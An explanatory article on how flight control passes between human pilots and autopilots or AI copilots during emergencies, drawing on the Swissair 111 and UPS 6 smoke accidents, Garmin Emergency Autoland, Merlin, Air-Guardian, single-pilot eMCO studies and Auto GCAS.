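# Handing over control between an AI copilot and a human pilot in an emergency

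## Pilots, autopilots and AI copilots

In an emergency, control of an aircraft can pass between the pilots and the software that helps them fly, sometimes within seconds. If a pilot faints from lack of oxygen, the automation is left to fly, while an autopilot that loses a sensor it needs may disconnect and return control to the pilot. Engineers and regulators have decades of experience with such transfers between pilots and conventional autopilots, but far less with the newer systems that companies sell or test as AI copilots, some of which can talk to air traffic control and land the aircraft. Anyone designing or judging a transfer of control should first know how two human pilots do it.

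### How a crew shares the flying

An airliner normally carries two pilots. At any moment one of them, the pilot flying, controls the flight path, either by hand or by giving the autopilot targets and watching it follow them. The other, the pilot monitoring, checks the instruments and the pilot flying's actions, talks to air traffic control and runs the checklists. The captain and the first officer (the "copilot" of everyday speech) commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain keeps final responsibility for the aircraft in either role.

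Both pilots have working controls, so they say aloud who is using them. A pilot who wants to take over says "I have control", and the colleague lets go and answers "you have control". A pilot who wants to give control away says "you have control" and keeps flying until the colleague answers. Flight instructors in the United States teach a three-part version, in which the first speaker repeats the opening phrase at the end. The exchange guards against both pilots flying at once or, worse, neither of them flying. A captain who says "I have control" and hears no answer also learns that something may be wrong with the colleague. Software that takes or returns control needs some equivalent of that answer.

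The pilot monitoring also helps in ways that aren't in the job description. According to Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, the computer scientist Sami Makaleinen told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference that pilots calm each other, keep each other alert by talking, and test their perceptions with questions such as "Did you hear that weird sound?" Each may also notice early signs of illness in the other, including mild hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). That safeguard is weaker when cabin pressure fails, because both pilots breathe the same air and a slow leak can impair them both, but it is still an argument against flying with one pilot. Under a proposed airline practice, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other rests. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that nobody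 could yet sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO would be as safe as today's two-pilot crews.

### What conventional automation does

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold targets that the pilot has entered, such as an altitude, a route or an approach path. On most light aircraft, a traditional autopilot does not land the plane. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* says this of traditional autopilots in general, but airliner crews already use automatic landing systems in bad weather, as BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a Bulgarian news report, points out. The crew still chooses the airport and runway, sets up the approach and watches the aircraft fly it.

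An autothrottle controls engine power, usually to hold a speed. If thrust falls while only the autopilot is working, an autopilot set to hold altitude will raise the nose to stay level, and the aircraft will slow down. If no pilot is watching, the aircraft will approach a stall, at which the wing no longer produces enough lift. Many autothrottles therefore also guard against flying too slowly or too fast.

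Flight-envelope protection acts even while the pilot is flying by hand. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer interprets the pilot's movements of the controls and can limit a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope. Airbus generally sets firm limits, while Boeing makes the controls heavier but lets the pilot exceed the limits by using more force. The computer relies on measurements of airspeed and of the angle at which air meets the wing, and errors in these can remove the protection or trigger it wrongly. Because the pilot and computer share control even in "manual" flight, the spoken exchange does not fully describe who has control.

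An AI copilot is software that does part of a pilot's work, from advising to flying the aircraft. Some AI copilots are rule-based, meaning that engineers specified what the system does in each condition. Others are machine-learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford researcher, said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that present cockpit automation works "within a narrowly defined scope", whereas newer systems are designed to handle a broader range of unexpected situations. His laboratory builds such systems, so he has a stake in the claim, though he also said that the industry has a long way to go in hardening the technology.

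The word "copilot" also implies a lower rank. Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz (2023) argue in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* that the human remains the pilot, who assigns and withdraws the AI's tasks and keeps ultimate responsibility. Yet they expect a co-pilot to take over tasks as a back-up when needed. These expectations can conflict in an emergency. A pilot who cannot think clearly cannot supervise the software, which then has to act without the human direction that defines a copilot's role.

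### Handover and takeover

A handover transfers control from one party, human or automatic, to another. A takeover is the same event from the perspective of the party that assumes control. In a structured handover, the receiving party gets a warning and a report of the aircraft's condition, then confirms that it accepts control, and there is a fallback if nobody accepts. Two pilots who swap roles in a quiet cruise usually manage all of this easily, since the fallback is for the pilot flying to keep flying. An unstructured takeover lacks at least one of these elements.

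On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft 200 rapidly lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Emergency Autoland, a system made by the avionics company Garmin, took control from its two pilots. The pilots were conscious but let the system continue, and it landed the plane near Denver.

Control passed the other way, from autopilot to pilot, on China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. After an engine failed, the crew of the Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot, which countered the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and plunged about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Sellen and Horvitz use the case to illustrate pilots who lack the awareness to step in correctly. The captain accepted control in a loose sense, because he chose to take it. But he was not told explicitly how much correction the autopilot had been applying, and the aircraft was in a worse state than he supposed.

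### What exists in late 2026

In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for the cockpit. The most useful way to sort these products is by their authority over the controls, because software that cannot move the controls can mislead a pilot but cannot take over the aircraft. EASA uses a similar principle to grade AI applications into levels.

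| System | Authority over the controls | Rule-based or learned | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and US Air Force checklist assistant | None; it advises | Developers call it AI; type of model not stated | Research prototype, tried in flight |
| Air-Guardian (MIT) | Shares control with the pilot | Learned | Research prototype |
| Merlin Pilot | Flies under a pilot's authorisation | Language processing learned; flight control not stated | In testing, certification under way |
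| Reliable Autonomy System | Flies under a pilot's supervision | Rule-based | In testing, certification under way |
| Emergency Autoland (Garmin) | Full, in emergencies only | Rule-based | Certified since 2020 |

The checklist assistant runs on an ordinary iPad. A pilot facing a fault would normally leaf through manuals and checklists; the assistant searches them and returns guidance within seconds. FlightGlobal describes two sets of trials. In one, Stanford researchers used a simulator to test rare and complex failures, including cascading ones, that they considered too dangerous to attempt in the air. In the other, 24 students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 with and without the assistant to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous faults. The team was still analysing the results when FlightGlobal reported on the trials. The assistant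 never takes control of the aircraft. The risk is that a pilot follows bad advice or is distracted from flying by reading the screen.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* describes Air-Guardian, a system built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that compares the pilot's attention with a neural network's. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The network processes images of the scene, and an algorithm extracts a saliency map, which shows the parts of the image that most influence the network's output. The pilot steers as long as the two patterns agree, but if they diverge, Air-Guardian intervenes through a software layer that regulates both the pilot's control actions and its own. It is meant to act earlier than a conventional safety system, which intervenes only after the pilot's control has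 become unsafe.

The researchers tested Air-Guardian in simulation and in real flight and reported lower risk and a higher rate of success, but the task was navigating to a target point, which is quite different from handling an emergency. When the pilot's attention diverges from the network's, the pilot may have missed something, or may be looking at something the network has missed, such as smoke coming from a panel. The takeover also appears unstructured, since the published description includes no warning to the pilot and no acceptance. Feedback on the prototype included a suggestion to add an indicator, perhaps a bar, to show when the guardian takes control, which is a basic requirement for a handover design.

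Merlin, a Boston company, has software that flies the whole trip while a pilot approves its actions. On a test flight that CNN joined, a Cessna Caravan took off, flew and landed in a slight crosswind while the test pilot kept his hands off the controls. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a synthetic voice. When the pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to a new course. The software was flying both before and after he spoke, so he approved the turn without taking control. This kind of approval depends on a pilot who can follow a proposal, judge it and answer.

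The aircraft on that flight carried an "experimental" label, and Merlin Pilot is not yet certified. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand leads the certification work in coordination with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and communication system had passed Stage of Involvement 3, the third of four reviews that a regulator conducts during the development of aviation software. This review confirms that the company has tested and verified the software against its requirements. Merlin and the authority have also agreed what evidence the company will have to supply for the machine-learned language processing. Later that month, Ryan (2026) reported in *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* that Merlin may now approve certain aircraft design changes internally, which speeds up modifications but does not certify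 the autonomy. Work on large aircraft is at an earlier stage. Merlin completed a preliminary design review for the C-130J military transport in March, but integration and flight testing are still ahead (Merlin, 2026). The company calls its product "AI-powered" but identifies only the language-processing component as machine-learned.

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, does not call its system AI. "We don't use AI on the airplane," its chief executive, Robert Rose, told NBAA, the American business-aviation association. He expects the company's algorithms to meet the FAA's existing standards. Its product is an autopilot that stays on from taxi to landing, which the FAA calls "continuous autopilot engagement". Most traditional autopilots cannot taxi, take off or land, according to AIN (2023). Reliable Robotics says that its system also resolves conflicts with other traffic autonomously,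 and that the FAA has accepted its certification plans.

In April, AIN's *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System* (2026) gave 2028 as the target for certification. UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation*, citing TechCrunch, reports a newer estimate from Rose of 18 to 24 months, which points to the same year. In that first version, a pilot stays in the cockpit and operates the system through a touchscreen. Rose estimates that moving the pilot to a ground station would take at least three years to certify. The company is already demonstrating remote supervision. It flew a remotely piloted Caravan at Albuquerque this autumn, although the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*. An autopilot that is always on removes many routine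 handovers, but any that remain will come to a pilot with little recent practice at flying by hand.

Emergency Autoland is the only one of the five systems in regular service. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* dates its first certification to May 2020, on the Piper M600 SLS, a single-engine turboprop. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit. Four models were added in 2026, including the first twin-engine jets. A passenger can start the system with a button, or it can start itself when it detects no interaction from the pilot. It then selects an airport, plots a route around terrain and bad weather, talks to air traffic control and lands. The newly approved Epic E1000 AX has several activation buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped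 With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, the one in Colorado.

### Where the evidence on handovers comes from

Most of the evidence about handovers in flight comes from accidents and experiments involving autopilots and other conventional, rule-based automation. Newer systems have added very little so far, and smooth demonstrations add the least because they don't test how well a pilot takes over. For example, Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* that a converted Caravan sent across the United States by Joby, an air-taxi company, covered 3,199 miles without control inputs from its safety pilot.

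Some of the older evidence on automation should also apply to AI copilots. Sellen and Horvitz draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, "Ironies of Automation", and on a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. People who have been attending to something else then have to work out what is happening before they can act. This difficulty arises in the person, so it would probably be no smaller if a neural network had been flying instead of a set of rules.

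A conventional autopilot that loses its sensor data will often disconnect and sound an alarm, so the pilot knows that something has happened, although the one on Flight 006 masked the trouble while it stayed engaged. Sellen and Horvitz warn that today's AI models can produce output that is plausible but false. If a learned system did that while flying, it might not disconnect or sound an alarm when the pilot should take over.

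## What smoke does to the crew, the aircraft and the time available

When there is smoke on an aircraft, the crew may have to act before they know its source. A burning smell can come from a galley, from oil leaking into the air supply or from a wire smouldering behind a panel. The pilots' role depends on where the smoke is. If it is in the cabin, the cabin crew normally fight it, and the pilots get involved only if the cabin crew can't control it. Smoke in the cockpit, or from somewhere outside the cabin, needs immediate action from the pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) make this distinction in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study that the Dutch and German aerospace centres carried out for EASA and whose views are not necessarily EASA's.

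All the autopilots in this section are conventional and rule-based.

### The steps of a smoke emergency

The first sign of a fire may be an alarm or a smell. Cargo holds often have smoke detectors, but the spaces behind panels and above ceilings generally don't. After Swissair Flight 111 crashed in 1998, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded in *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* that detection in such places relied mostly on the crew's senses, which could not reliably find a hidden fire. Detectors can also miss a fire or raise a false alarm, as the later section on disagreeing sensors discusses.

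The pilots then put on oxygen masks and, if necessary, smoke goggles. A mask protects a pilot's breathing but makes talking harder. On the MD-11, the three-engined airliner that Swissair was flying, each mask has a microphone and a rocker switch that sends the pilot's voice either to the other pilot or to the radio. About twelve minutes into the Swissair emergency, an air traffic controller heard a sentence in Swiss German that the first officer had meant for the captain. The two pilots of UPS Flight 6, a cargo Boeing 747 that caught fire after leaving Dubai in 2010, could not hear each other through their headsets after they put on their masks. A captain who says "I have control" through a mask can't assume that anyone in the cockpit heard it. Software such as Merlin's, which waits for a spoken "Authorize", has the same weakness and would need a button as well.

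The crew then look for the source, mostly by elimination. They switch off part of the air-conditioning or electrical system and wait to see whether the smoke thins. If it doesn't, they restore that part and try another. In Swissair's Air Conditioning Smoke checklist for the MD-11, pilots first switched off the economy mode, in which fans recirculate cabin air. If that made no difference, they put the air system into manual, turned the economy mode back on and shut down one of the three air-conditioning packs, which condition air drawn from the engines. If the smoke continued, they restored that pack and shut down another. Each test takes time, during which a fire somewhere else keeps burning.

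Meanwhile somebody has to choose an airport, check its weather, load the arrival route into the flight management system (the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it) and fly the descent. Crews can troubleshoot first and divert if that fails, or turn towards an airport at once and troubleshoot on the way. The Canadian investigators argued that crews should prepare to land at once and treat any smoke as an out-of-control fire until somebody had proved otherwise. Some of the resulting landings would be unnecessary, because contaminated air from the engines causes smells and smoke fairly often. The two accidents below suggest that these unnecessary landings are worth accepting.

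### How the checklist can disconnect the autopilot

If the pilots suspect an electrical fault, or can't tell what they are dealing with, they start cutting power, which can affect the automation. On the MD-11, Swissair's checklist for smoke or fumes of unknown origin began with the CABIN BUS switch, which cuts electrical power to the cabin. (A bus is a shared supply line that feeds many pieces of equipment.) The pilots control the aircraft's main supplies with the SMOKE ELEC/AIR selector, a four-position rotary switch on the overhead panel. A pilot pushes it in and turns it clockwise, the only direction it turns. Each new position restores whatever the last one switched off, then removes power from another set of systems, until the selector returns to normal.

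According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, DC Bus 1 powers the aircraft's Autopilot 1 and DC Bus 3 powers Autopilot 2. A crew flying on Autopilot 2 should therefore expect to lose it when the selector cuts power to DC Bus 3, even if nothing on that bus is causing the smoke. This is an inference from the wiring, not an observed event, and would be wrong only if Autopilot 2 had a second power supply.

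So the checklist itself can cause a handover, even if nothing fails. One pilot turns a selector as the procedure requires, and the other has to fly by hand, wearing a mask and perhaps unable to see much. But the pilots know when this is about to happen. The captain of Swissair 111, who also taught in the simulator, taught his students that before turning the selector, whoever was reading the checklist had to tell the pilot flying which services would be lost. Because the two autopilots have separate power supplies, a crew might in principle also avoid the handover by engaging the one that will keep its power.

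Designers of an AI copilot would have to work out which buses feed it and what happens to it at each position of such a selector. Pilots need a way to switch it off because its own electronics could overheat, which is a reason not to give it a protected supply that the smoke checklist doesn't cut off. The Canadian investigators reported a survey of in-flight entertainment systems that companies had added to aircraft through design modifications. In about 10% of cases, pilots could not cut power to the entertainment system without interfering with essential systems. A retrofitted AI copilot could easily have the same flaw, and some crews would be relying on it to fly.

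### Swissair 111

Swissair 111 left New York for Geneva on the evening of 2 September 1998 with 229 people on board. It was cruising at 33,000 feet when the first officer, who was flying, remarked on an unusual smell in the cockpit. Thirty-six seconds later he handed control to the captain to get up and look, and he soon reported that there was nothing more to see. A flight attendant could smell something in the cockpit but had noticed nothing in the cabin. No alarm or recorded fault indicated a fire, and the pilots agreed that the problem was the air conditioning.

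They were wrong. The fire was spreading above the ceiling, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the recirculation fan filters would probably have removed most of the smoke particles early on, so the clean cabin air was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Smoke became visible again about two and a half minutes after the first smell. A minute later the captain made a "Pan Pan" call, which signals an urgent problem short of a full emergency, and named Boston, about 300 nautical miles behind them, as a place to land. The controller suggested Halifax, which was 56 miles away. Just under five minutes after the first smell, the captain handed control back to the first officer, and both pilots then put on their masks.

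The first officer flew with the autopilot engaged and soon handled the radio too, while the captain dealt with the cabin crew, the charts and the checklist. The approach charts for Halifax were in a bag that neither pilot could reach from his seat, so a flight attendant had to move it. Halifax was not in the route stored in the flight management system, so the first officer had to enter it during the descent. The aircraft was also too high for a direct approach and well above its normal landing weight. At ten minutes the pilots decided to dump fuel and accepted a turn south, towards the sea, to do it. This would have been a sensible plan if the trouble really had been in the air conditioning.

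At 13 minutes 7 seconds the captain reached the CABIN BUS switch. Switching it off stopped the recirculation fans, which had been drawing the air above the forward ceiling away from the cockpit. That air would then have flowed mainly towards the pilots.

Autopilot 2 disconnected 24 seconds later. The investigators attributed this to probable fire damage in the wiring rather than to the switch. The pilots got the normal warning, a flashing red "AP OFF" and a warbling tone. Pressing the autopilot disconnect switch on the control wheel usually silences the tone, but on this aircraft the disconnect switch drew power from the same circuit as Autopilot 2. The tone continued until the cockpit voice recorder stopped a minute and a half later. Autopilot 1 did not engage, though nobody knows whether the pilots tried it. The first officer told the controller that he had to fly manually and asked for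 a band of altitudes to work within.

At 14 minutes 28 seconds the aircraft lost another electrical supply. Two of the captain's three displays would have gone blank, and the third would soon have shown a red X. The first officer told the captain that he was doing nothing but flying. At 14 minutes 55 seconds, 84 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he said his side was all dark and mentioned the standby instruments. The aircraft hit the sea 20 minutes 40 seconds after the first smell, and everyone on board died.

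Several things favoured this transfer of control. The first officer was awake, in his seat and already responsible for the flight path, and the alarm was unmistakable. But the aircraft he took over was about to lose its main instruments, at night, and the small standby instruments sat low in the centre of the panel. The investigators later argued that standby instruments should be in the pilots' normal line of vision and have power independent of the aircraft's electrical system. Swissinfo reported that Swissair fitted its MD-11s with a secondary display that combined airspeed, altitude, attitude and heading and had a battery that lasted at least 45 minutes.

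An immediate emergency descent would not have got the aircraft to the runway before its systems began to fail. *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111* reproduces a passage from the investigation that analyses an ideal descent. The autopilot would still have disconnected at the same moment, about five nautical miles from the runway, and the other failures would have followed during the approach. The aircraft could have crossed the runway threshold no earlier than 2 minutes and 8 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, by which time both flight recorders had already lost power. The MD-11's autopilots could land the aircraft automatically, but they would have been unavailable for the last five miles of this descent. An AI copilot that took over promptly and flew perfectly would have had the same problem if it shared the autopilots' wiring.

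### UPS 6

On 3 September 2010, UPS 6, a Boeing 747 freighter with two pilots aboard, was climbing towards 32,000 feet on its way from Dubai to Cologne when smoke detectors set off an alarm bell for the forward main deck. The cargo there included lithium batteries. Within eight seconds of the alarm, the captain had said that he would fly the aircraft and the first officer had answered "Okay". This account comes from *Uncontained Cargo Fire Leading to Loss of Control Inflight*, the final report of the GCAA, the United Arab Emirates' civil aviation authority.

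A controller offered Doha, 100 nautical miles away, but the captain chose to return to Dubai. AeroInside's *UPS B744 at Dubai on Sep 3rd 2010, cargo fire* lists an official finding that the crew did not follow the checklist's instruction to land at the nearest airport.

The fire procedure on this aircraft depressurises the main deck and shuts down two of the three air-conditioning packs. Pack 1 should keep running, because its air keeps the cockpit at a slightly higher pressure, which is the only effective barrier against the smoke. But Pack 1 also stopped, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

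Less than three minutes after the alarm, the fire had severely damaged the flight control systems, though the FAA's *Boeing 747-44AF* puts this within four minutes. The aircraft's pitch no longer responded normally, and smoke was pouring into the cockpit. The crew reported that they could not see the radios. Then the captain's oxygen supply stopped without warning. The GCAA's synopsis puts this five and a half minutes after the alarm, and its chronology puts it nearer seven. The captain left his seat, toxic gases incapacitated him, and he did not return.

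The first officer flew alone for the last 20 minutes and 27 seconds. He could not see outside or read his primary flight display, which shows attitude, speed and altitude. He couldn't see the radio panel well enough to change frequency, so passing aircraft relayed his messages to Bahrain, and controllers there passed them on by telephone. He crossed the edge of Dubai airport at 4,500 feet and about 340 knots, much too high and fast to land. Controllers offered him Sharjah, ten miles away, but the aircraft turned the other way and crashed. AeroInside also lists the finding that the smoke and multiple failures had overloaded the crew so much that they could not use the checklist effectively.

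According to AVweb's *2010 UPS 747 Crash Officially Tied To Lithium Batteries*, the investigators recommended full-face oxygen masks and "vision assurance devices", which give pilots a clear view of their instruments through smoke. Software that receives speed and altitude as electronic signals would not have needed such a device, and in that respect UPS 6 is a better argument for an AI copilot than Swissair 111. But the software would still have had to fly with damaged controls. A system certified to take over from a blinded pilot therefore needs a way to detect that the aircraft is no longer responding as it should.

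### How much time there was

| Time since first smell or alarm | Swissair 111 | UPS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots put on masks | Just over 5 min | About 2 min |
| Severe damage to flight controls | None established before the recorders stopped | Under 3 min (GCAA) or 4 min (FAA) |
| Autopilot | Disconnected at 13 min 31 s | Pilots disconnected it themselves in the first few minutes |
| Main instruments | First officer's displays dark at 14 min 55 s | Smoke reduced visibility from about 4 min |
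| Only one pilot left | Did not happen while the recorders ran | About 8 min |
| Crash or end of data | 20 min 40 s | 28 min 42 s |

Two accidents can't show how long a typical crew has. Both aircraft crashed, so these times describe fires that got out of control. The times are also measured from when somebody noticed the fire, which may be well after it began.

A pilot or an AI copilot can receive control properly only while someone can still communicate, information about the aircraft's condition is available and a means of control still works. Handovers should be planned around this period, not the time to the crash. On Swissair 111 this period lasted about thirteen minutes, and for most of it the crew believed they had an air-conditioning fault. On UPS 6 it lasted three or four minutes. A transfer that depends on the pilot reading a screen should happen early in this period or have another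 way to reach the pilot.

### Smoke after bird strikes on the Boeing 737 MAX

An engine can fill a cockpit with smoke without any fire on board. On 20 December 2023, the left engine of Southwest Airlines Flight 554, a Boeing 737-8, ingested a bird just after takeoff from New Orleans. Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* (2025) describes the acrid white smoke that followed. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, cleared the smoke and landed without injuries. A Southwest aircraft had a similar bird strike at Havana the same year.

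The smoke came from a safety feature of the aircraft's CFM LEAP-1B engines, a load reduction device that limits the vibration a damaged engine passes to the airframe. When the device activates, it can release oil into the hot engine, and the smoke feeds into the cockpit or the passenger cabin, according to Virginia Business.

In June 2025 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, raised the problem with the FAA, EASA, China's aviation regulator, Boeing and CFM. Aviacionline's *U.S. NTSB warns of smoke risk in 737 MAX cockpit* (2025) reports five recommendations. The only urgent one asked the FAA to make sure pilots knew Boeing's instructions for smoke after the device activates. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reports that the NTSB also urged Boeing and CFM to finish a software update and the FAA to require it across the 737 MAX fleet.

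The FAA told FlightGlobal that it agreed, and that it and Boeing had already alerted operators. The FAA had also advised operators to evaluate their procedures. Boeing then planned to have the update ready by the first quarter of 2026. Operators should check whether each of their aircraft has the update, because warning pilots helps them prepare for smoke but does not stop it.

These events call for a different response from the one for a hidden electrical fire. The engine damage is a strong clue to the source of the smoke, and cutting electrical power would do nothing about oil in the air supply. It could, however, disable the autopilot just after take-off, when the pilots are close to the ground and already dealing with a damaged engine. Even an AI copilot that only linked the engine event to the smoke and displayed the right checklist might help them avoid losing the autopilot.

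### Smoke with one pilot at the controls

On both accident flights, one pilot at first flew while the other talked, searched and read. With one pilot resting under eMCO, the other would initially have to do all of this.

In Rutten and colleagues' fire and smoke scenario, a lone pilot has to locate the fire by isolating one system after another and watching for a change. These "if-then" steps add to the workload, as do the mask and goggles. If the pilot can reach the fire, or a fixed extinguisher covers it, the pilot also has to discharge an extinguisher. If that doesn't fully work, the pilot has to plan a diversion, which means choosing an airport, checking the weather and loading an arrival route. Rutten and colleagues assume that airlines would prepare diversion plans before the flight to reduce this work. Even so, they want more research before anyone accepts that a lone pilot's workload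 and awareness would be good enough to match the safety of a normal crew.

They also assume that the lone pilot would alert the resting colleague immediately on suspecting a fire, and that the colleague could fight it while still groggy from sleep. But the pilot might not suspect a fire. The Swissair pilots had each other to consult, yet with only a faint smell and no alarm, they attributed the smell to the air conditioning within two minutes. A pilot alone at night might reasonably decide to let a colleague sleep.

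Waking the colleague at once would not immediately restore a full crew either. Earlier research cited by the study suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, longer than either accident took from first sign to crash. In the project's own simulator trials, crews handled an engine fire no worse, although they had difficulty working as a team again. EASA's guidance for today's short cockpit naps allows 20 minutes for recovery before a pilot takes control. By that guidance, a pilot woken at the first smell on Swissair 111 would still have needed another six and a half minutes when the autopilot disconnected.

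Under the eMCO concept, the autopilot is also expected to stay engaged throughout the single-pilot period. On an aircraft wired like the MD-11, turning the selector during the smoke procedure could disconnect it. The lone pilot would then have to fly by hand while working through the checklist and briefing a colleague who had just woken up.

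## When the automation should take control

A pilot hand-flying alone through smoke, with a colleague still half asleep, might welcome software that could take over. But the software needs a trigger, and no trigger is fully reliable. The automation may take over too late to save the aircraft, or it may take over from a healthy pilot, which complicates the emergency or creates one on a normal flight.

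The simplest trigger is a button that the pilot or a passenger can press. People can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a pilot talking nonsense. But a button is no use if everyone on board is unconscious, and on a cargo flight there may be nobody besides the crew to press it.

Software can also act when the pilot has not touched the controls for a set time. This needs no sensors on the pilot's body, but a healthy pilot may also touch little during a quiet cruise. Low cabin pressure is better evidence of danger, because the automation can measure it before the pilots pass out and the aircraft needs to descend whether or not they are conscious. Physiological signs such as heart rate or eye movements might reveal an illness before it affected the flying, if the sensors were good enough. If the automation predicts a collision, it can act without assessing the pilot's condition.

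The systems below that can take control of an aircraft are all rule-based. Machine learning is used only in some of the pilot monitors that researchers have proposed.

### How Emergency Autoland starts

The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, traces Emergency Autoland to the crash of a Learjet 35 in South Dakota in October 1999, which killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The pilots had not answered air traffic controllers for nearly four hours, and the NTSB concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated them. The passengers breathed the same air, so an Autoland button in the cabin would probably not have saved them.

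Garmin therefore gave the system automatic triggers as well as a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two of them, erratic flying and an emergency descent. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), adds a third, which is when the pilot has not interacted with the flight deck for a set period that can differ between day and night. Aircraft manufacturers configure many of these triggers, so two aircraft with Autoland may behave differently.

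If the flying becomes erratic, the system first levels the wings and steadies the aircraft in what Garmin calls level mode. It then checks whether the pilot responds. If the pilot doesn't respond and level mode stays on long enough, Autoland activates.

The path from a loss of cabin pressure to a landing has more steps:

1. Cabin pressure becomes abnormally low, and emergency descent mode starts. IFATCA's account suggests that it can also start when a pilot, perhaps short of oxygen, stops answering an on-screen message that asks whether they are alert. A pilot who is well presses a key to dismiss the message.
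2. Emergency descent mode flies the aircraft down to thicker air.
3. After the descent, the system checks again for a response.
4. If it detects none, Autoland activates. When the activation is automatic, the pilot has about two minutes to cancel before Autoland takes control. After a button press the delay is between zero and ten seconds, depending on the aircraft.
5. Autoland sets the emergency transponder code and flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or an obstacle is close. Then it turns towards an airport within 200 nautical miles and lands.

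This order makes sense because the early steps do little harm if the alarm is false. A needless descent burns some fuel and disrupts other traffic, but a needless landing could put the aircraft on the wrong runway in bad weather. The descent may also revive a pilot who lacked oxygen, which would make the check more reliable at the lower altitude than higher up. The check cannot establish that the pilots are unconscious, however. In December 2025, the King Air over Colorado followed this sequence through to a landing with two conscious pilots aboard.

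Autoland has also started when nobody seems to have needed it. An unidentified object struck a Cirrus SF50 jet on approach to Austin, Texas, in September 2024. According to IFATCA, preliminary data from the aircraft's maintenance computer showed that Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time. The pilot landed safely. Too few activations are on public record for anyone outside Garmin to work out a useful false-alarm rate.

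### Descending without landing

Some larger aircraft automate only the first part of this sequence. Dassault's Automatic Descent Mode, certified in 2013, works when the autopilot is on, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet and the cabin air is as thin as it would be at 9,700 feet or higher. The aircraft turns 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet. The mode stays active until someone disconnects the autopilot.

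When an Airbus A350 loses cabin pressure, it alerts the pilots and waits 15 seconds for them to act. If they do not, the autopilot begins a rapid descent to about 10,000 feet, or higher if terrain requires it. If the aircraft was following its planned route, it also moves about three nautical miles to the right of that route.

Fifteen seconds is also roughly how long a person can act usefully after a rapid decompression above 35,000 feet, according to FAA guidance cited in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024). This report comes from the same EASA project as the fire study and likewise does not represent EASA's views. After such a decompression, a pilot who has done nothing for 15 seconds is unlikely to do anything useful in the next 15, so a longer wait would gain little. Under eMCO, the resting pilot would have to sleep in an oxygen mask or put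 one on as soon as the alarm sounded.

### Auto GCAS waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) works without having to detect whether the pilot is conscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, at the last instant the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

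Fighter pilots dive towards the ground and fly low on purpose. A system that intervened early would keep interrupting them, and they would soon distrust it and want it switched off, which would leave them unprotected. The developers therefore ranked their requirements: the system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot and must prevent collisions, in that order. In Air Combat Command's wording, it should activate only "when required to prevent ground collisions".

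Auto GCAS made its first save during a steep strafing attack, when it recovered the aircraft "at the very last possible second", an Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The same rule later worked for a student pilot who had blacked out under high g-forces in a training flight. The system began to roll the F-16 upright, and the student woke up and pulled harder.

The American ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014, according to the latest published totals. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these totals at a conference. Israel is about to fit the system to its F-16s. The true number may be higher, because Lockheed Martin's website gives the same totals on a page that still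 describes events of 2019 as future ones. The totals also leave out unneeded pull-ups, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

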